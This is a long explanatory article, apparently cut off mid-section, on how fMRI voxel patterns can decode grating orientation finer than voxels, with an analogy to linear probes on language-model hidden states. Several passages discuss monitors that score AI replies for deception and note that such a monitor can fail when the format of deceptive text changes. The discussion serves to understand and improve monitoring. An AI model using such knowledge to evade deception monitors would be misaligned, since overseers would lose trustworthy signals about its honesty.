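# Can coarse, aggregated signals reveal fine-grained representations in brains and neural networks?

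## Voxels, orientation columns, hidden states and decoders

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is a common way to record activity across a living human brain without surgery. The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small volumes, called voxels, and returns one number for each voxel every few seconds. In 2005, two research groups showed people striped patterns, called gratings, and used a simple statistical classifier to work out the stripes' orientation from voxels 3 mm wide. *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005) reported one of these experiments. The result was surprising because neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to receive visual input, are grouped by the edge orientation they respond to most strongly, in columns less than 1 mm wide. A 3 mm voxel covers several columns with different preferences,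 so its number should be about the same for every orientation.

Researchers argued for nearly two decades about how this was possible. A similar question has since come up for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Such a model computes many millions of internal numbers to produce one reply, and a monitor designed to detect deception, for example, usually reduces them to a single score. In both cases, people try to infer fine detail from a coarse summary.

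### What a voxel measures

An fMRI scanner does not detect nerve impulses. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, the flow and oxygen content of the nearby blood change, and the scanner picks up the magnetic effect of the change in oxygen. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal, or BOLD. At ordinary field strengths a voxel measures 2 to 4 mm along each side, according to Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, who put the density of cortical grey matter at roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A 3 mm cube holds 27 cubic millimetres, so one that grey matter filled completely would contain about 1.35 million neurons. (Published figures vary a good deal. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, give 40,000 for a voxel of about this size, which is fewer than Weldon and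 Olman's density implies for a single cubic millimetre.)

The sum is also blurred. Veins carry deoxygenated blood away from the active neurons and up towards the surface of the cortex, and the usual BOLD technique is most sensitive to the larger veins, as Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI*. Kamitani and Tong estimated that the signal spreads several millimetres beyond the site of the activity. A voxel's response therefore depends on the local blood vessels as well as the local neurons.

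BOLD also does not count the impulses that neurons send out, so even a perfectly sharp voxel would not show which neurons had fired. In *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (2012), Logothetis reviews experiments that recorded BOLD and electrical activity together in monkeys. The BOLD response followed the input to an area and the processing inside it more closely than it followed the area's output. The strongest evidence came from cases where the output impulses stopped but the blood response continued undiminished. The signal can also rise when excitation and inhibition increase together.

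### The layout of V1

V1 has two kinds of spatial order, at very different scales. The coarser one is a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring points on the retina send their signals to neighbouring points in V1. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) explain in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* that one direction along the cortical surface corresponds to the angle around the centre of gaze, and the other to the distance from it, on a roughly logarithmic scale. Ordinary voxels resolve this map easily.

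The map contains orientation columns, which run through the depth of the cortex and are about 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide in humans. Kamitani and Tong (2005) cited the narrower widths found in monkeys, 0.3 to 0.5 mm. Columns for different orientations sit side by side throughout V1. The difficulty, as de Lange and Ekman (2018) explain in *Framing orientation selectivity*, is that an unbiased sample 2 to 3 mm wide would include neurons with every possible preference.

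Suppose that about four columns fit along the edge of a 3 mm voxel, and so about sixteen across its face. Suppose also that each column prefers either horizontal or vertical gratings, and responds with 10 units to the orientation it prefers and 2 units to the other. If eight columns prefer each orientation, the voxel's average response is 6 units for both gratings and there is nothing to decode. If nine prefer horizontal and seven prefer vertical, the average is 6.5 units for the horizontal grating and 5.5 for the vertical one. The 8-unit difference in each column has shrunk to a 1-unit difference in the voxel.

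An uneven mix of columns is one of several things that could bias a voxel toward one orientation. A preference that varied smoothly across the whole map would also have this effect, and so might a vein that drained some columns more than others.

### Training and testing a decoder

A difference that small in one voxel is of little use by itself. A decoder is a classifier that combines many voxels in order to predict what the person was seeing. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the method with an imaginary experiment on two gratings. If there are N voxels, each showing of a grating yields N numbers, which fix a point in a space of N dimensions. A linear decoder puts a flat boundary between the points for one grating and the points for the other. In practice it computes a weighted sum

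s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where each x is the response of one voxel, each w is the weight for that voxel, and b is a constant. A positive s counts as "horizontal" and a negative s as "vertical". Training means choosing the weights and the constant from trials whose orientation the experimenter already knows. Broadly, voxels that lean towards horizontal end up with positive weights and voxels that lean towards vertical with negative ones.

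High accuracy on the training trials is little evidence that a decoder will work on new data. As Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) point out in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a program that stored every brain image with its label would make no errors on those images. It would be useless on a new one. Linear decoders have a milder form of this problem because brain studies usually have more voxels than trials, and with so many weights to adjust, some combination will fit the noise. The remedy is cross-validation, which means training the decoder on part of the data, testing it on the rest, then repeating with a different part held out and averaging the results.

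Haenelt and colleagues provide an example, though they decoded which eye had been shown a picture, not the picture's orientation. Each scanning session consisted of ten runs. They trained the decoder on nine runs (576 time points), tested it on the remaining run (64 time points), and repeated this until every run had been the test run. They used only the training runs to choose which 200 points on the cortical surface to feed to the decoder. If the test run had influenced this choice, some of its answers would have leaked into the training.

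Holding out whole runs matters because an fMRI signal closely resembles the signal a few seconds later, so a random split of time points would put near-copies of the same data in both the training and test data. Varoquaux and colleagues recommend leaving out entire sessions or people where possible, and 10 to 20 per cent of the data at a time instead of a single sample. Even with good practice, they found typical confidence intervals of about 10 per cent, which is wide for a field where effects are often modest. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, decoded two orientations from fMRI in two macaque monkeys. The decoder reached about 66 per cent in V1 in both animals, clearly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but 57.5 per cent in a later visual area of one animal did not pass their test for significance.

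### d′ and AUROC

Percentage correct depends partly on where the decoder's boundary sits. Two other measures look only at how far apart the scores are.

The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the difference between the average scores in two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The lopsided voxel above averaged 6.5 units for one grating and 5.5 for the other. If its response varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 4 units, d′ is 1/4, or 0.25, and the two conditions overlap almost completely. Adding together 100 voxels like it, each with independent noise, multiplies the difference by 100 but the noise by only 10, because independent errors partly cancel. This raises d′ to 2.5. With bell-shaped noise and a boundary halfway between the averages, the share of correct answers rises from 55 to 89 per cent.

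Many weak signals can combine into one good one if their noise is independent, but the noise in voxels is not fully independent. Head movement and blurred blood flow disturb neighbouring voxels together, and simply adding voxels up does not reduce the noise they all share. A decoder can sometimes remove this noise by subtraction. If two voxels have opposite orientation biases, subtracting one from the other cancels the shared noise and keeps the orientation signal.

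AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a monitor gives three deceptive replies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If both groups' scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, d′ and AUROC can be converted directly into each other. A d′ of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.57, and a d′ of 2.5 to an AUROC of 0.96.

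### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each hidden state produces 60,000 hidden states, or 480 million numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a hidden state. The most common kind uses the same weighted sum as before, with the entries of the hidden state in place of the voxels. Researchers again train it on some texts and test it on others. Pooling reduces the hidden states or scores of many tokens to a single hidden state or score by taking the mean, the maximum or a weighted combination with learned weights.

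fMRI measures neural activity indirectly, through blood flow, but anyone who runs the model can read all 480 million numbers exactly. The monitor's designer therefore chooses to average them, rather than being forced to by the instrument, and the "noise" in d′ is mostly variation from one text to the next. Some mixing remains even without averaging. Researchers usually model a feature, meaning a property that the network represents, as a direction in the space of hidden states, and a network can hold more features than that space has dimensions. When it does, the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

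Probes resemble brain decoders because the idea came from neuroscience, according to Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) in *Probing artificial neural networks*. They include Kamitani and Tong among the early examples and date the method's arrival in artificial networks to work by several groups in 2016. Kamitani and Tong had warned that a flexible, non-linear decoder might detect orientation itself and so misrepresent the brain's own tuning. In language research, Hewitt and Liang similarly showed in 2019 that an overly flexible probe can memorise randomly assigned labels. Both fields tend to use linear classifiers, partly to avoid these problems.

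### Presence, origin and use

When a decoder works, it shows that the signal contains information about the thing decoded. To conclude that the brain or network represents that thing, we also need to know which structure put the information there and whether the system uses it.

Presence is the easiest to establish. If a decoder beats chance on properly separate data, the signal carries some information that distinguishes the conditions.

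Accuracy alone does not show where the decoded information comes from. Twelve years after the first orientation experiments, Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, still called it unclear how much of the information came from columns, from maps spanning the whole area, and from scales in between. A probe trained on honest and deceptive texts has the same problem if the two also differ in wording or layout.

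A brain or network may not use the information that a decoder can recover from it. de-Wit and colleagues distinguish information that an experimenter can receive from information that the rest of the brain can receive. Each neuron in V2, the next visual area, takes its input from a small region of V1, whereas a decoder often draws on all of V1. A scientist could therefore decode a pattern spread across V1 that is unavailable to any neuron in V2. Ivanova and colleagues give the retina as an extreme case, since a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from its activity, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. They also cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that the researchers had inserted at random into half of a network's inputs.

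Experimenters can test more directly in networks than in brains whether a pattern is used, because they can erase or alter it in the hidden states and see whether the output changes. But a change in output doesn't show which layer uses the information. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm a model's performance even if the model does its part-of-speech processing several layers later.

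For some practical purposes, such as checking whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, the experimenter is the intended receiver of the signal, and de-Wit and colleagues accept that whether the brain itself uses it then matters less. Similarly, a monitor on a language model can raise a useful alarm from information the model never uses. The signal's origin is harder to ignore, because a monitor that relies on a format shared by the deceptive texts in its training data may fail when that format changes.

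## 2005: orientation decoded from voxels wider than the columns

*Nature Neuroscience* published the two orientation experiments together in the spring of 2005. Both groups used a 3-tesla scanner and voxels 3 mm wide. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues had already used patterns of voxels to tell which category of object, such as faces or houses, a person was looking at. But Kamitani and Tong noted that those patterns spread over 1 to 5 cm of cortex, and orientation columns are more than ten times narrower.

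### Seen and attended orientations

Kamitani and Tong scanned four people, who kept their eyes on a central point while a ring of black and white stripes flashed on and off around it. In each 16-second trial, the stripes had one of eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, and each person saw every orientation 20 to 24 times. The stripes shifted position at random from flash to flash, so any one point in the ring was black about as often as it was white, whatever the orientation. The decoder therefore could not have been relying on dark and light areas in a blurred copy of the image in V1. A linear decoder failed when given the raw pixels of such images, but succeeded when Kamitani and Tong first passed the pixels through filters that respond to edges, roughly as V1 neurons do.

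For the brain data, the decoder computed eight weighted sums over 400 voxels from V1 and V2, one for each orientation, and chose the orientation with the largest sum. The root-mean-square errors for the four people were 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees, compared with 52.8 for random guessing. Most mistakes landed on a neighbouring orientation, and the decoder almost never confused gratings at right angles. Two people had a second scan, 31 and 40 days after the first. A decoder trained on the first scan did nearly as well on the second, with errors of 18.9 and 21.7 degrees, so the voxels' biases must be fairly stable.

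People might have moved their eyes slightly in a way that depended on the stripes, which would have changed activity all over V1, in both hemispheres. To test this, Kamitani and Tong showed separate gratings in the left and right halves of the visual field. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half. Activity in one hemisphere predicted the grating in the half it receives with 96.1 per cent accuracy, but the other grating with only 54.9 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

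In a further experiment, the same people looked at a plaid made of two overlapping gratings, one at 45 degrees and one at 135. A coloured spot indicated which grating to watch for small changes in stripe width. The plaid was the same whichever grating they were asked to watch. Using 800 voxels from V1 to V4, the decoder picked the attended grating nearly 80 per cent of the time, and the effect also held in all four people when the decoder used only V1. Kamitani and Tong had trained this decoder only on single gratings, so attending to one grating in the plaid had evidently made the brain's activity more like its activity when that grating appeared alone.

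### Invisible orientations

Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex*, showed four participants gratings tilted 45 degrees to the left or right, and decoded the tilt from a single brain image at a time. (The paper gives the time for one image as 2 seconds in its results and 1.3 seconds in its methods.) This was an easier choice than in Kamitani and Tong's study, but the decoder had much less data to use. Kamitani and Tong had averaged over whole 16-second trials, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

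Haynes and Rees took the 100 voxels in V1 that responded most strongly to the gratings. About 30 per cent of them had a statistically significant preference for one tilt, before correction for the number of tests. The preferences were repeatable, with correlations between the first and second halves of the data ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 across people. Decoding the tilt from the best single voxel was about 60 per cent accurate. Accuracy reached about 80 per cent with 20 to 50 voxels and then levelled off. V1's average response did not differ between the two gratings.

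Haynes and Rees hid the grating in their second experiment. It appeared for 17 milliseconds about five times a second, between much longer flashes of a mask made of lines in both orientations. After 15 seconds, the participants guessed which way the hidden grating was tilted, and were right 50.3 per cent of the time. The decoder was right about 57 per cent of the time, and above chance for each of the four participants. If the noise is normally distributed, 80 per cent correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, and 57 per cent to a d′ of about 0.35. Most of the signal was lost, either because of the mask or because the hidden gratings were physically different from the visible ones. Haynes and Rees concluded that V1 can process an orientation that the person is unaware of, so such processing is not sufficient for conscious vision.

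### An unbalanced sample in every voxel

Both groups offered much the same explanation. *Imaging orientation selectivity* (Boynton, 2005), a commentary in the same issue, illustrated it by simulating a 9 by 9 mm sheet of orientation columns and dividing it into nine 3 mm voxels. Each voxel covered a broad range of preferred orientations, but some had more cortex devoted to one orientation than to another. Gratings of different orientations would therefore produce slightly different patterns across the nine voxels, and a decoder could learn the difference.

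The imbalance arises because columns are irregular. Haynes and Rees pointed out that the preferred orientation sometimes stays the same for 1 to 2 mm along the cortex and elsewhere changes abruptly. The cortex is also folded, so a voxel often cuts through it at an angle. They simulated voxels of this size on published maps from monkeys and found moderate biases. Kamitani and Tong added that uneven blood vessels could bias a voxel even if the columns were perfectly regular.

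An example with invented numbers shows how much a decoder could gain from this. If columns are patches 0.8 mm wide, about 14 of them fit across the face of a 3 mm voxel. Suppose that each patch prefers one of two gratings, as if by the toss of a coin, and responds 1 per cent more strongly to the one it prefers. Each patch then contributes a difference of either +1% or −1%. Over many voxels these differences average to zero, but within any one voxel they rarely cancel exactly. The typical difference left over is

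1% / √14 ≈ 0.27%

Suppose also that each voxel's response varies from trial to trial by 1 per cent, independently of the others. A typical voxel then has a d′ of 0.27, which gives 55 per cent correct. The best decoder weights each voxel by its own bias, and for 100 voxels this gives

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₀₀²) ≈ √(100 × 0.27²) ≈ 2.7

or about 91 per cent correct.

The weights are essential because about half the voxels lean one way and half the other. Averaging the 100 voxels without weights would shrink the typical difference to 0.027 per cent and the noise to 0.1 per cent, so d′ would fall back to 0.27. This agrees with Haynes and Rees's finding that the average response of V1 was uninformative. Among 100 voxels, about one should have its patches split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2. Decoding from a voxel with that split would be correct 64 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per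 cent they observed for single voxels. However, this agreement is weak evidence for columns, because small biases from any other source would add up in the same way if they varied between voxels.

Boynton was unsure how well the method would work with larger voxels. A voxel containing too many columns should respond almost equally to every orientation, but a larger voxel also gives a more reliable signal, so voxel size might not affect the results much. In the invented example, doubling a voxel's width would quadruple the number of patches in it but only halve its typical bias.

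### Regular columns and blurred signals

The example depends heavily on the assumption that a coin toss sets each patch's preference. If the patches alternated strictly between the two preferences, 14 of them would split seven and seven and leave no difference. If one patch at the edge had no partner, the difference would be 1%/14, or 0.07 per cent, and decoding from 100 such voxels would be only 64 per cent correct. Real orientation maps repeat imperfectly, so they lie somewhere between strict alternation and coin tosses.

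Kamitani and Tong simulated a row of 100,000 columns sampled by 100 voxels, and shifted the voxels slightly from trial to trial, as small head movements would. When the preferred orientation advanced by the same amount from each column to the next, their decoder did poorly. When they added a little random variation to the steps, it did about as well as it had with real brains. Without the voxel shifts, it could decode orientation even from the regular row.

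This last result is aliasing, a term Boynton used for the whole effect. A finely striped shirt can show broad false bands on a television screen because each point of the screen picks up a slightly different part of the stripes. Similarly, a fixed grid of voxels could turn the regular spacing of the columns into a coarser pattern. Kamitani and Tong thought this was unlikely to matter much in practice because people's heads and brains move too much.

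The blurring of the signal by blood flow is a more serious obstacle to aliasing. *Modeling and analysis of mechanisms underlying high-resolution functional MRI of cortical columns* (Chaimow, 2019) describes a simulation, first published in 2011, that used realistic values for the blur, the voxels and the noise. It modelled ocular dominance columns, which respond more strongly to one eye than the other and form a pattern that repeats about every 2 mm. Orientation columns are on a similar scale, since a full set of orientations occupies about 2 by 2 mm of human cortex, according to *A Global Orientation Map in the Primary Visual Cortex (V1)*. For a 3-tesla scanner, Chaimow used a blur 3.5 mm wide.

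If the blur is bell-shaped, the share of a pattern's contrast that survives it is

exp(−2π²σ² / L²)

where L is the distance over which the pattern repeats and σ is the standard deviation of the blur, here about 1.5 mm. A pattern that repeats every 2 mm keeps roughly one part in 50,000 of its contrast. One that repeats every 10 mm keeps about 65 per cent. The blur acts before the scanner divides the signal into voxels, so almost nothing of the columns' regular rhythm is left to alias. Chaimow accordingly found that this rhythm could not contribute to decoding at 3 tesla. Any usable signal from the columns had to come from their irregularities, which produce slight surpluses of one preference over areas much larger than a column.

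Those surpluses are small. In the invented example, a 3.5 mm blur would make each voxel draw on nearly 60 patches instead of 14. Its typical bias would halve to 0.13 per cent, and accuracy with 100 voxels would fall from 91 to about 74 per cent. Even with the most favourable settings, Chaimow's simulation predicted worse decoding than experimenters had already achieved at 3 tesla. Chaimow concluded that irregular columns probably contributed to the signal, but that some of it came from elsewhere, such as organisation on a much larger scale or veins that drained some columns more than others.

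The model can also guide the choice of voxel size, a use that *Optimization of functional MRI for detection, decoding and high-resolution imaging* (Chaimow, Uğurbil and Shmuel, 2018) developed further. For regular columns, the best voxel width was about half the distance over which the pattern repeats, or 1 mm for a 2 mm pattern. For irregular columns, the best width depended less on that distance and differed between decoding and reconstructing the columns' layout. The width of the blur affected the results more than the strength of the response or the kind of noise. At 7 tesla, Chaimow estimated a blur of only 1.02 mm for the usual BOLD method, and at that width a 2 mm pattern would keep about 40 per cent of its contrast.

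Yao (2015), in *Mechanisms of functional MRI based decoding of oriented grating stimuli*, tested the possible sources in cats, which can be studied with methods too invasive for people. Yao scaled the voxels to be as coarse, relative to the cats' orientation columns, as 3 mm voxels are in humans. In visual area 17, decoding relied on patterns much coarser than the columns, and irregularities in the column layout contributed nothing. In neighbouring area 18, the voxels could pick up the slowest-varying part of the irregularities, and the coarser patterns made no clear contribution. Large blood vessels carried some orientation information, but it added nothing to what the grey matter already provided, which makes veins a less likely explanation, at least in cats. The difference between the two areas also suggests that no single answer holds for all columns, and human V1 could resemble either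 area.

Both groups had checked for one kind of coarse pattern in 2005, a stronger response to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. Haynes and Rees found no difference in bias between the parts of the ring where the stripes pointed that way and the parts where they did not. Kamitani and Tong divided the visual field into 16 wedges and equalised the average response of every wedge on every trial. The average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, so they inferred that most of the information was local. But equalising the wedges would not remove a coarse pattern that changed with distance from the centre of gaze. Kamitani and Tong also chose their voxels with a slightly narrower ring, to avoid misleading signals that the ring's edges might produce. Later researchers disputed whether such precautions were enough.

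### Noise that voxels share

The invented example also assumed that each voxel's noise was independent. Subtraction can remove noise that raises or lowers all the voxels' responses together. Noise is damaging when it resembles the signal, raising the responses of voxels that prefer one grating and lowering those of voxels that prefer the other.

Suppose that, on top of its independent noise of 1 per cent, each voxel has a small fluctuation of this second kind, typically 0.1 per cent. For N voxels,

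d′ = 0.27√N / √(1 + 0.01N)

Accuracy drops from 91 to 83 per cent with 100 voxels, and from more than 99 to 88 per cent with 400. It can never exceed 91 per cent, however many voxels the decoder uses. This ceiling may be one reason why Haynes and Rees's accuracy levelled off after 20 to 50 voxels, although they also added voxels in order from the most biased to the least, so the later ones were less informative.

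Researchers have since built this kind of noise into their models. *Modeling correlated noise is necessary to decode uncertainty* (2017) simulated 500 voxels and included noise that was correlated between voxels according to how similar their orientation preferences were.

### The term "hyperacuity"

Vision scientists already used the word "hyperacuity" for people's ability to notice misalignments finer than the spacing of the receptors in the eye. In brain imaging, it came to mean that voxel patterns carry information from structures smaller than a voxel, though neither the 2005 experiments nor Boynton's commentary used the word. *The Effect of Spatial Smoothing on Representational Similarity* (Hendriks, Daniels and colleagues, 2017) connects the term with a 2010 study by Op de Beeck, who doubted the claim because deliberately blurring the data did not reduce the information in it. *fMRI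 orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (Alink, Krugliak and colleagues, 2013) describes the hope behind hyperacuity, that an ordinary 3-tesla scanner might give access to information at the level of columns.

Voxels could reveal orientation columns in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, columns cause some of the differences between voxels, as they would if irregularities in their layout left each voxel with more columns preferring some orientations than others. In the stronger sense, voxels show how the columns are arranged or tuned. The 2005 experiments did not support the stronger claim, and Haynes and Rees said explicitly that their signal could not be used to study the detailed tuning of individual columns.

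### Findings that do not depend on the source

Wherever the signal came from, activity in early visual cortex differs reliably with the orientation of a grating, and the difference is large enough to decode the orientation from a single trial. Kamitani and Tong's tests across weeks and between hemispheres also remain valid, since they did not rely on any assumption about columns.

The attention result is similarly secure. The plaid was the same whichever grating people attended to, so the decoder could not have used differences in the image to identify the attended grating. But if the decoder learned a coarse pattern from the single gratings, then attention shifted activity towards that pattern, and the experiment does not show that attention acts on individual columns.

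Haynes and Rees's decoder distinguished two displays of invisible gratings that participants could not tell apart, so V1 contained information that they could not report. But *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* later attributed most of the orientation information in fMRI to the way gratings meet the edges of their aperture. If the decoder relied on something similar, the experiment would be weaker evidence that orientation-selective neurons had processed the invisible gratings.

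Comparisons between visual areas depend especially on what produced the orientation signal. Kamitani and Tong's average decoding errors were about 30 degrees in V1 and V2, 40 in V3 and 46 in V4. They linked the decline in accuracy to the weaker columnar organisation of higher areas in monkeys, which makes sense only if columns produced the signal. Unlike Kamitani and Tong, Haynes and Rees found that accuracy dropped substantially between V1 and V2. They could decode invisible gratings reliably only from V1, but they warned that the areas differ so much in size and structure that V2 and V3 might still have responded weakly.

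## 2006 to 2013: fine columns or a map spread across the cortex

A voxel could prefer one orientation simply because of where it sits in V1's map of the visual field. In 2006, Sasaki and colleagues reported that V1 in humans and monkeys responds more strongly to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze, a preference called the radial bias. Mannion and colleagues found a similar preference in people in 2010. A voxel that represents a spot directly above the centre of gaze responds a little more to vertical stripes, and a voxel for a spot directly to the right responds a little more to horizontal ones.

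A decoder could use this bias without any signal from columns. A vertical grating would produce slightly stronger responses in voxels representing the areas above and below the centre of gaze, and a horizontal grating would do the same in voxels representing the left and right. These differences would cancel in the average over V1, which did not differ between gratings in Haynes and Rees's data. The pattern would also be many millimetres wide, so the blurring of the blood-flow signal and small head movements would hardly affect it. In 2013, Alink and colleagues estimated that the radial bias raised or lowered the signal by about 0.025 per cent, roughly one eightieth of the region's response to gratings, which was about 2 per cent. A decoder can combine these small differences across hundreds of voxels.

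### Smoothing and lost information

In 2010, Op de Beeck tried to tell the two accounts apart by smoothing the scans before decoding them. If each voxel's bias came from its own chance sample of columns, neighbouring voxels would have unrelated biases, and averaging them should cancel much of the signal. If the bias came from a broad map, neighbours would share it, and averaging would mostly remove noise. Smoothing did not hurt the decoding. It also made the patterns from repeated showings of the same stimulus more alike, which happened in Op de Beeck's simulations only when the representation was larger than a voxel. Op de Beeck took both results as evidence of a large-scale organisation.

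Kamitani and Sawahata (2010), in *Spatial smoothing hurts localization but not information*, replied that smoothing makes a pattern look vaguer without removing anything from it. Take two neighbouring voxels, A and B. A horizontal grating produces average responses of 6.5 units in A and 5.5 in B, and a vertical grating produces the reverse. Smoothing then replaces each response with three quarters of itself and one quarter of its neighbour:

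A′ = 0.75A + 0.25B

B′ = 0.25A + 0.75B

The averages for the horizontal grating become 6.25 and 5.75, so the difference between the voxels shrinks from 1 unit to 0.5. But A′ − B′ is half of A − B on every trial, so the noise in the difference also halves, and d′ stays the same. The original responses are also easy to recover, since A = 1.5A′ − 0.5B′ and B = 1.5B′ − 0.5A′.

With more voxels, smoothing multiplies the list of responses x by a matrix K, giving x′ = Kx. If K has an inverse, every linear decoder of the original data has an exact twin for the smoothed data:

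wᵀx = (wᵀK⁻¹)x′

The usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) smoothing can be reversed because it shrinks fine patterns without reducing them to zero. To show this, Kamitani and Sawahata blurred a photograph of 120 by 109 pixels with a kernel whose standard deviation was 50 pixels, then restored it completely.

Some kinds of averaging do destroy information. If the two voxels above had contributed equally to A′ and B′, both averages would be 6 units for either grating. Merging small voxels into fewer large ones is also irreversible, as is a filter that cuts out fine patterns. Blurring by blood flow is harmful because it shrinks the signal before the scanner adds its noise at full size, whereas software shrinks the signal and the noise together. This is why a decoder could not recover a 2 mm pattern by amplifying the one part in 50,000 that survives the blur at 3 tesla.

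A decoder must also learn its weights from limited data. Alink and colleagues explained that the Fisher linear discriminant, one such decoder, gives identical results before and after Gaussian smoothing if it uses the measured correlations between voxels. The support vector machine, which both they and Op de Beeck used, is not guaranteed to do so and is more sensitive to patterns with large amplitudes. Smoothing can therefore raise or lower its accuracy. If its accuracy stays the same, the original signal could still have been fine-grained.

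Kamitani and Sawahata gave a separate answer to the finding that smoothing made repeated patterns more alike. Op de Beeck's simulated voxels sampled the same cortex every time. In real scans the head moves, and software corrects for small movements by interpolating between neighbouring voxels. After a 1 mm movement, a corrected 3 mm voxel might combine two thirds of one measured voxel with one third of the next. When Kamitani and Sawahata added these movements and corrections to the simulation, smoothing made repeated patterns more alike even when they came from structures smaller than a voxel. They also noted that greater similarity between repeats of one stimulus does not necessarily make that stimulus easier to distinguish from another, because the patterns for different stimuli may become more alike too.

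They also questioned the idea that large voxels must carry less information about small structures. If a voxel contains M cells with random preferences, its typical surplus of one preference grows in proportion to √M. Its total noise does too if each cell's noise is independent, so a large voxel is as informative as a small one. But this compares equal numbers of voxels. Doubling the width of the voxels leaves a quarter as many in a fixed area of cortex, which would halve d′. Any noise that the cells shared would also grow faster than √M.

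Kamitani and Sawahata's reply undermined Op de Beeck's evidence for a coarse map but supplied no evidence for columns. They described the smoothing results as consistent with both accounts.

### Voxels as filters in space and time

All these calculations treat a voxel as a box that adds up whatever lies inside it. In the same debate, Kriegeskorte, Cusack and Bandettini argued that blood vessels complicate which activity a voxel picks up and when. Some of the blood in a voxel has drained from elsewhere, with a delay that depends on its route.

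*Voxel + venules = multipronged sensor of fine-grained pattern information?*, a web page from the MRC CBU, the Cambridge research unit where Kriegeskorte worked, describes a simulation of this process. The simulation was based on a drawing of the blood vessels in a slice of human cortex. Blood moved through the capillaries at 0.5 mm per second towards the nearest venule, a small vein, then along the venule at 5 mm per second towards the cortical surface. At 100-millisecond intervals after a moment of neural activity, the simulation traced which parts of the cortex contributed to the signal in a 1 mm wide voxel.

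The voxel essentially sampled its own contents in the first measurement, but by the ninth it was sampling a scattered set of zones around it. The extent of these zones depended on the speed of the blood and the length of each measurement, not on voxel size. Capillary blood travels only 0.05 mm in 100 milliseconds, so the zones could be much thinner than an orientation column. A voxel that samples this way could in principle respond to patterns that a plain local average would remove, and a neighbouring voxel with different vessels would respond to different patterns.

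MRC CBU calls this a "toy simulation", and it shows only that the effect is possible. Ordinary experiments would also lose most of the fine timing. Kamitani and Tong, for example, averaged over 16-second trials. At the simulated speed, capillary blood would travel 8 mm in that time, so the thin zones would largely merge. But the merged region could still contain more blood from some columns than from others.

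### Information at several scales

In *Multiscale pattern analysis of orientation-selective activity in the primary visual cortex* (2010), Swisher, Gatenby and colleagues used high-resolution scans of cats and humans to look for orientation information at different spatial scales. They removed either the fine or the coarse part of each activity pattern and tried to decode orientation from the rest. Accuracy fell as they removed more of the fine detail, but it stayed well above chance when they removed the coarse patterns. If a radial map consisted only of coarse patterns, it did not seem able to explain this.

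Swisher and colleagues concluded that orientation produces a reliable signal at the scale of millimetres, probably because the columns and their blood vessels are irregular. They expected fMRI to be sensitive to irregular columns elsewhere in the brain too. A signal at this scale would fit the idea that chance surpluses of one orientation preference can extend over areas wider than a column. But the filters sorted patterns only by size, so linking the signal to columns required an assumption about the shape of the alternative, a map spread across the cortex.

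Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, tested that assumption by decoding the angle of a stimulus around the centre of gaze, which has no known connection to irregular columns. They decoded it from V1 after the same kinds of filtering, and the results were almost identical to those for orientation. Accuracy fell after smoothing and remained well above chance when only the finer patterns were left.

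A large map can contain fine patterns because it has abrupt reversals and irregularities. The preferred angle rises steadily across V1, then reverses at the border with V2, roughly like a triangle wave. A perfect triangle wave contains waves with a third and a fifth of its wavelength, at a ninth and a twenty-fifth of its amplitude. Irregularities in the map's layout on the cortex add more fine detail. Successful decoding after coarse patterns are removed is therefore weak evidence for columns.

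Alink and colleagues objected to the comparison because the wedges that Freeman and colleagues used to map visual angle had sharp edges, which should produce sharp edges in the brain's response even if the map is smooth. They also noted that the preferred angle changes rapidly across the part of V1 that represents central vision. These objections limit how similarly the two results can be interpreted, but they do not support the assumption that a map produces only coarse patterns.

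### Removing the map

Freeman and colleagues also measured the orientation map directly. They scanned three people with 2 mm voxels while a grating turned through 16 orientations every 24 seconds. The grating filled a ring between 4.5 and 9.5 degrees from the centre of gaze. In another session, two opposite checkerboard wedges rotated around the same ring, which showed the angular position that each voxel represented.

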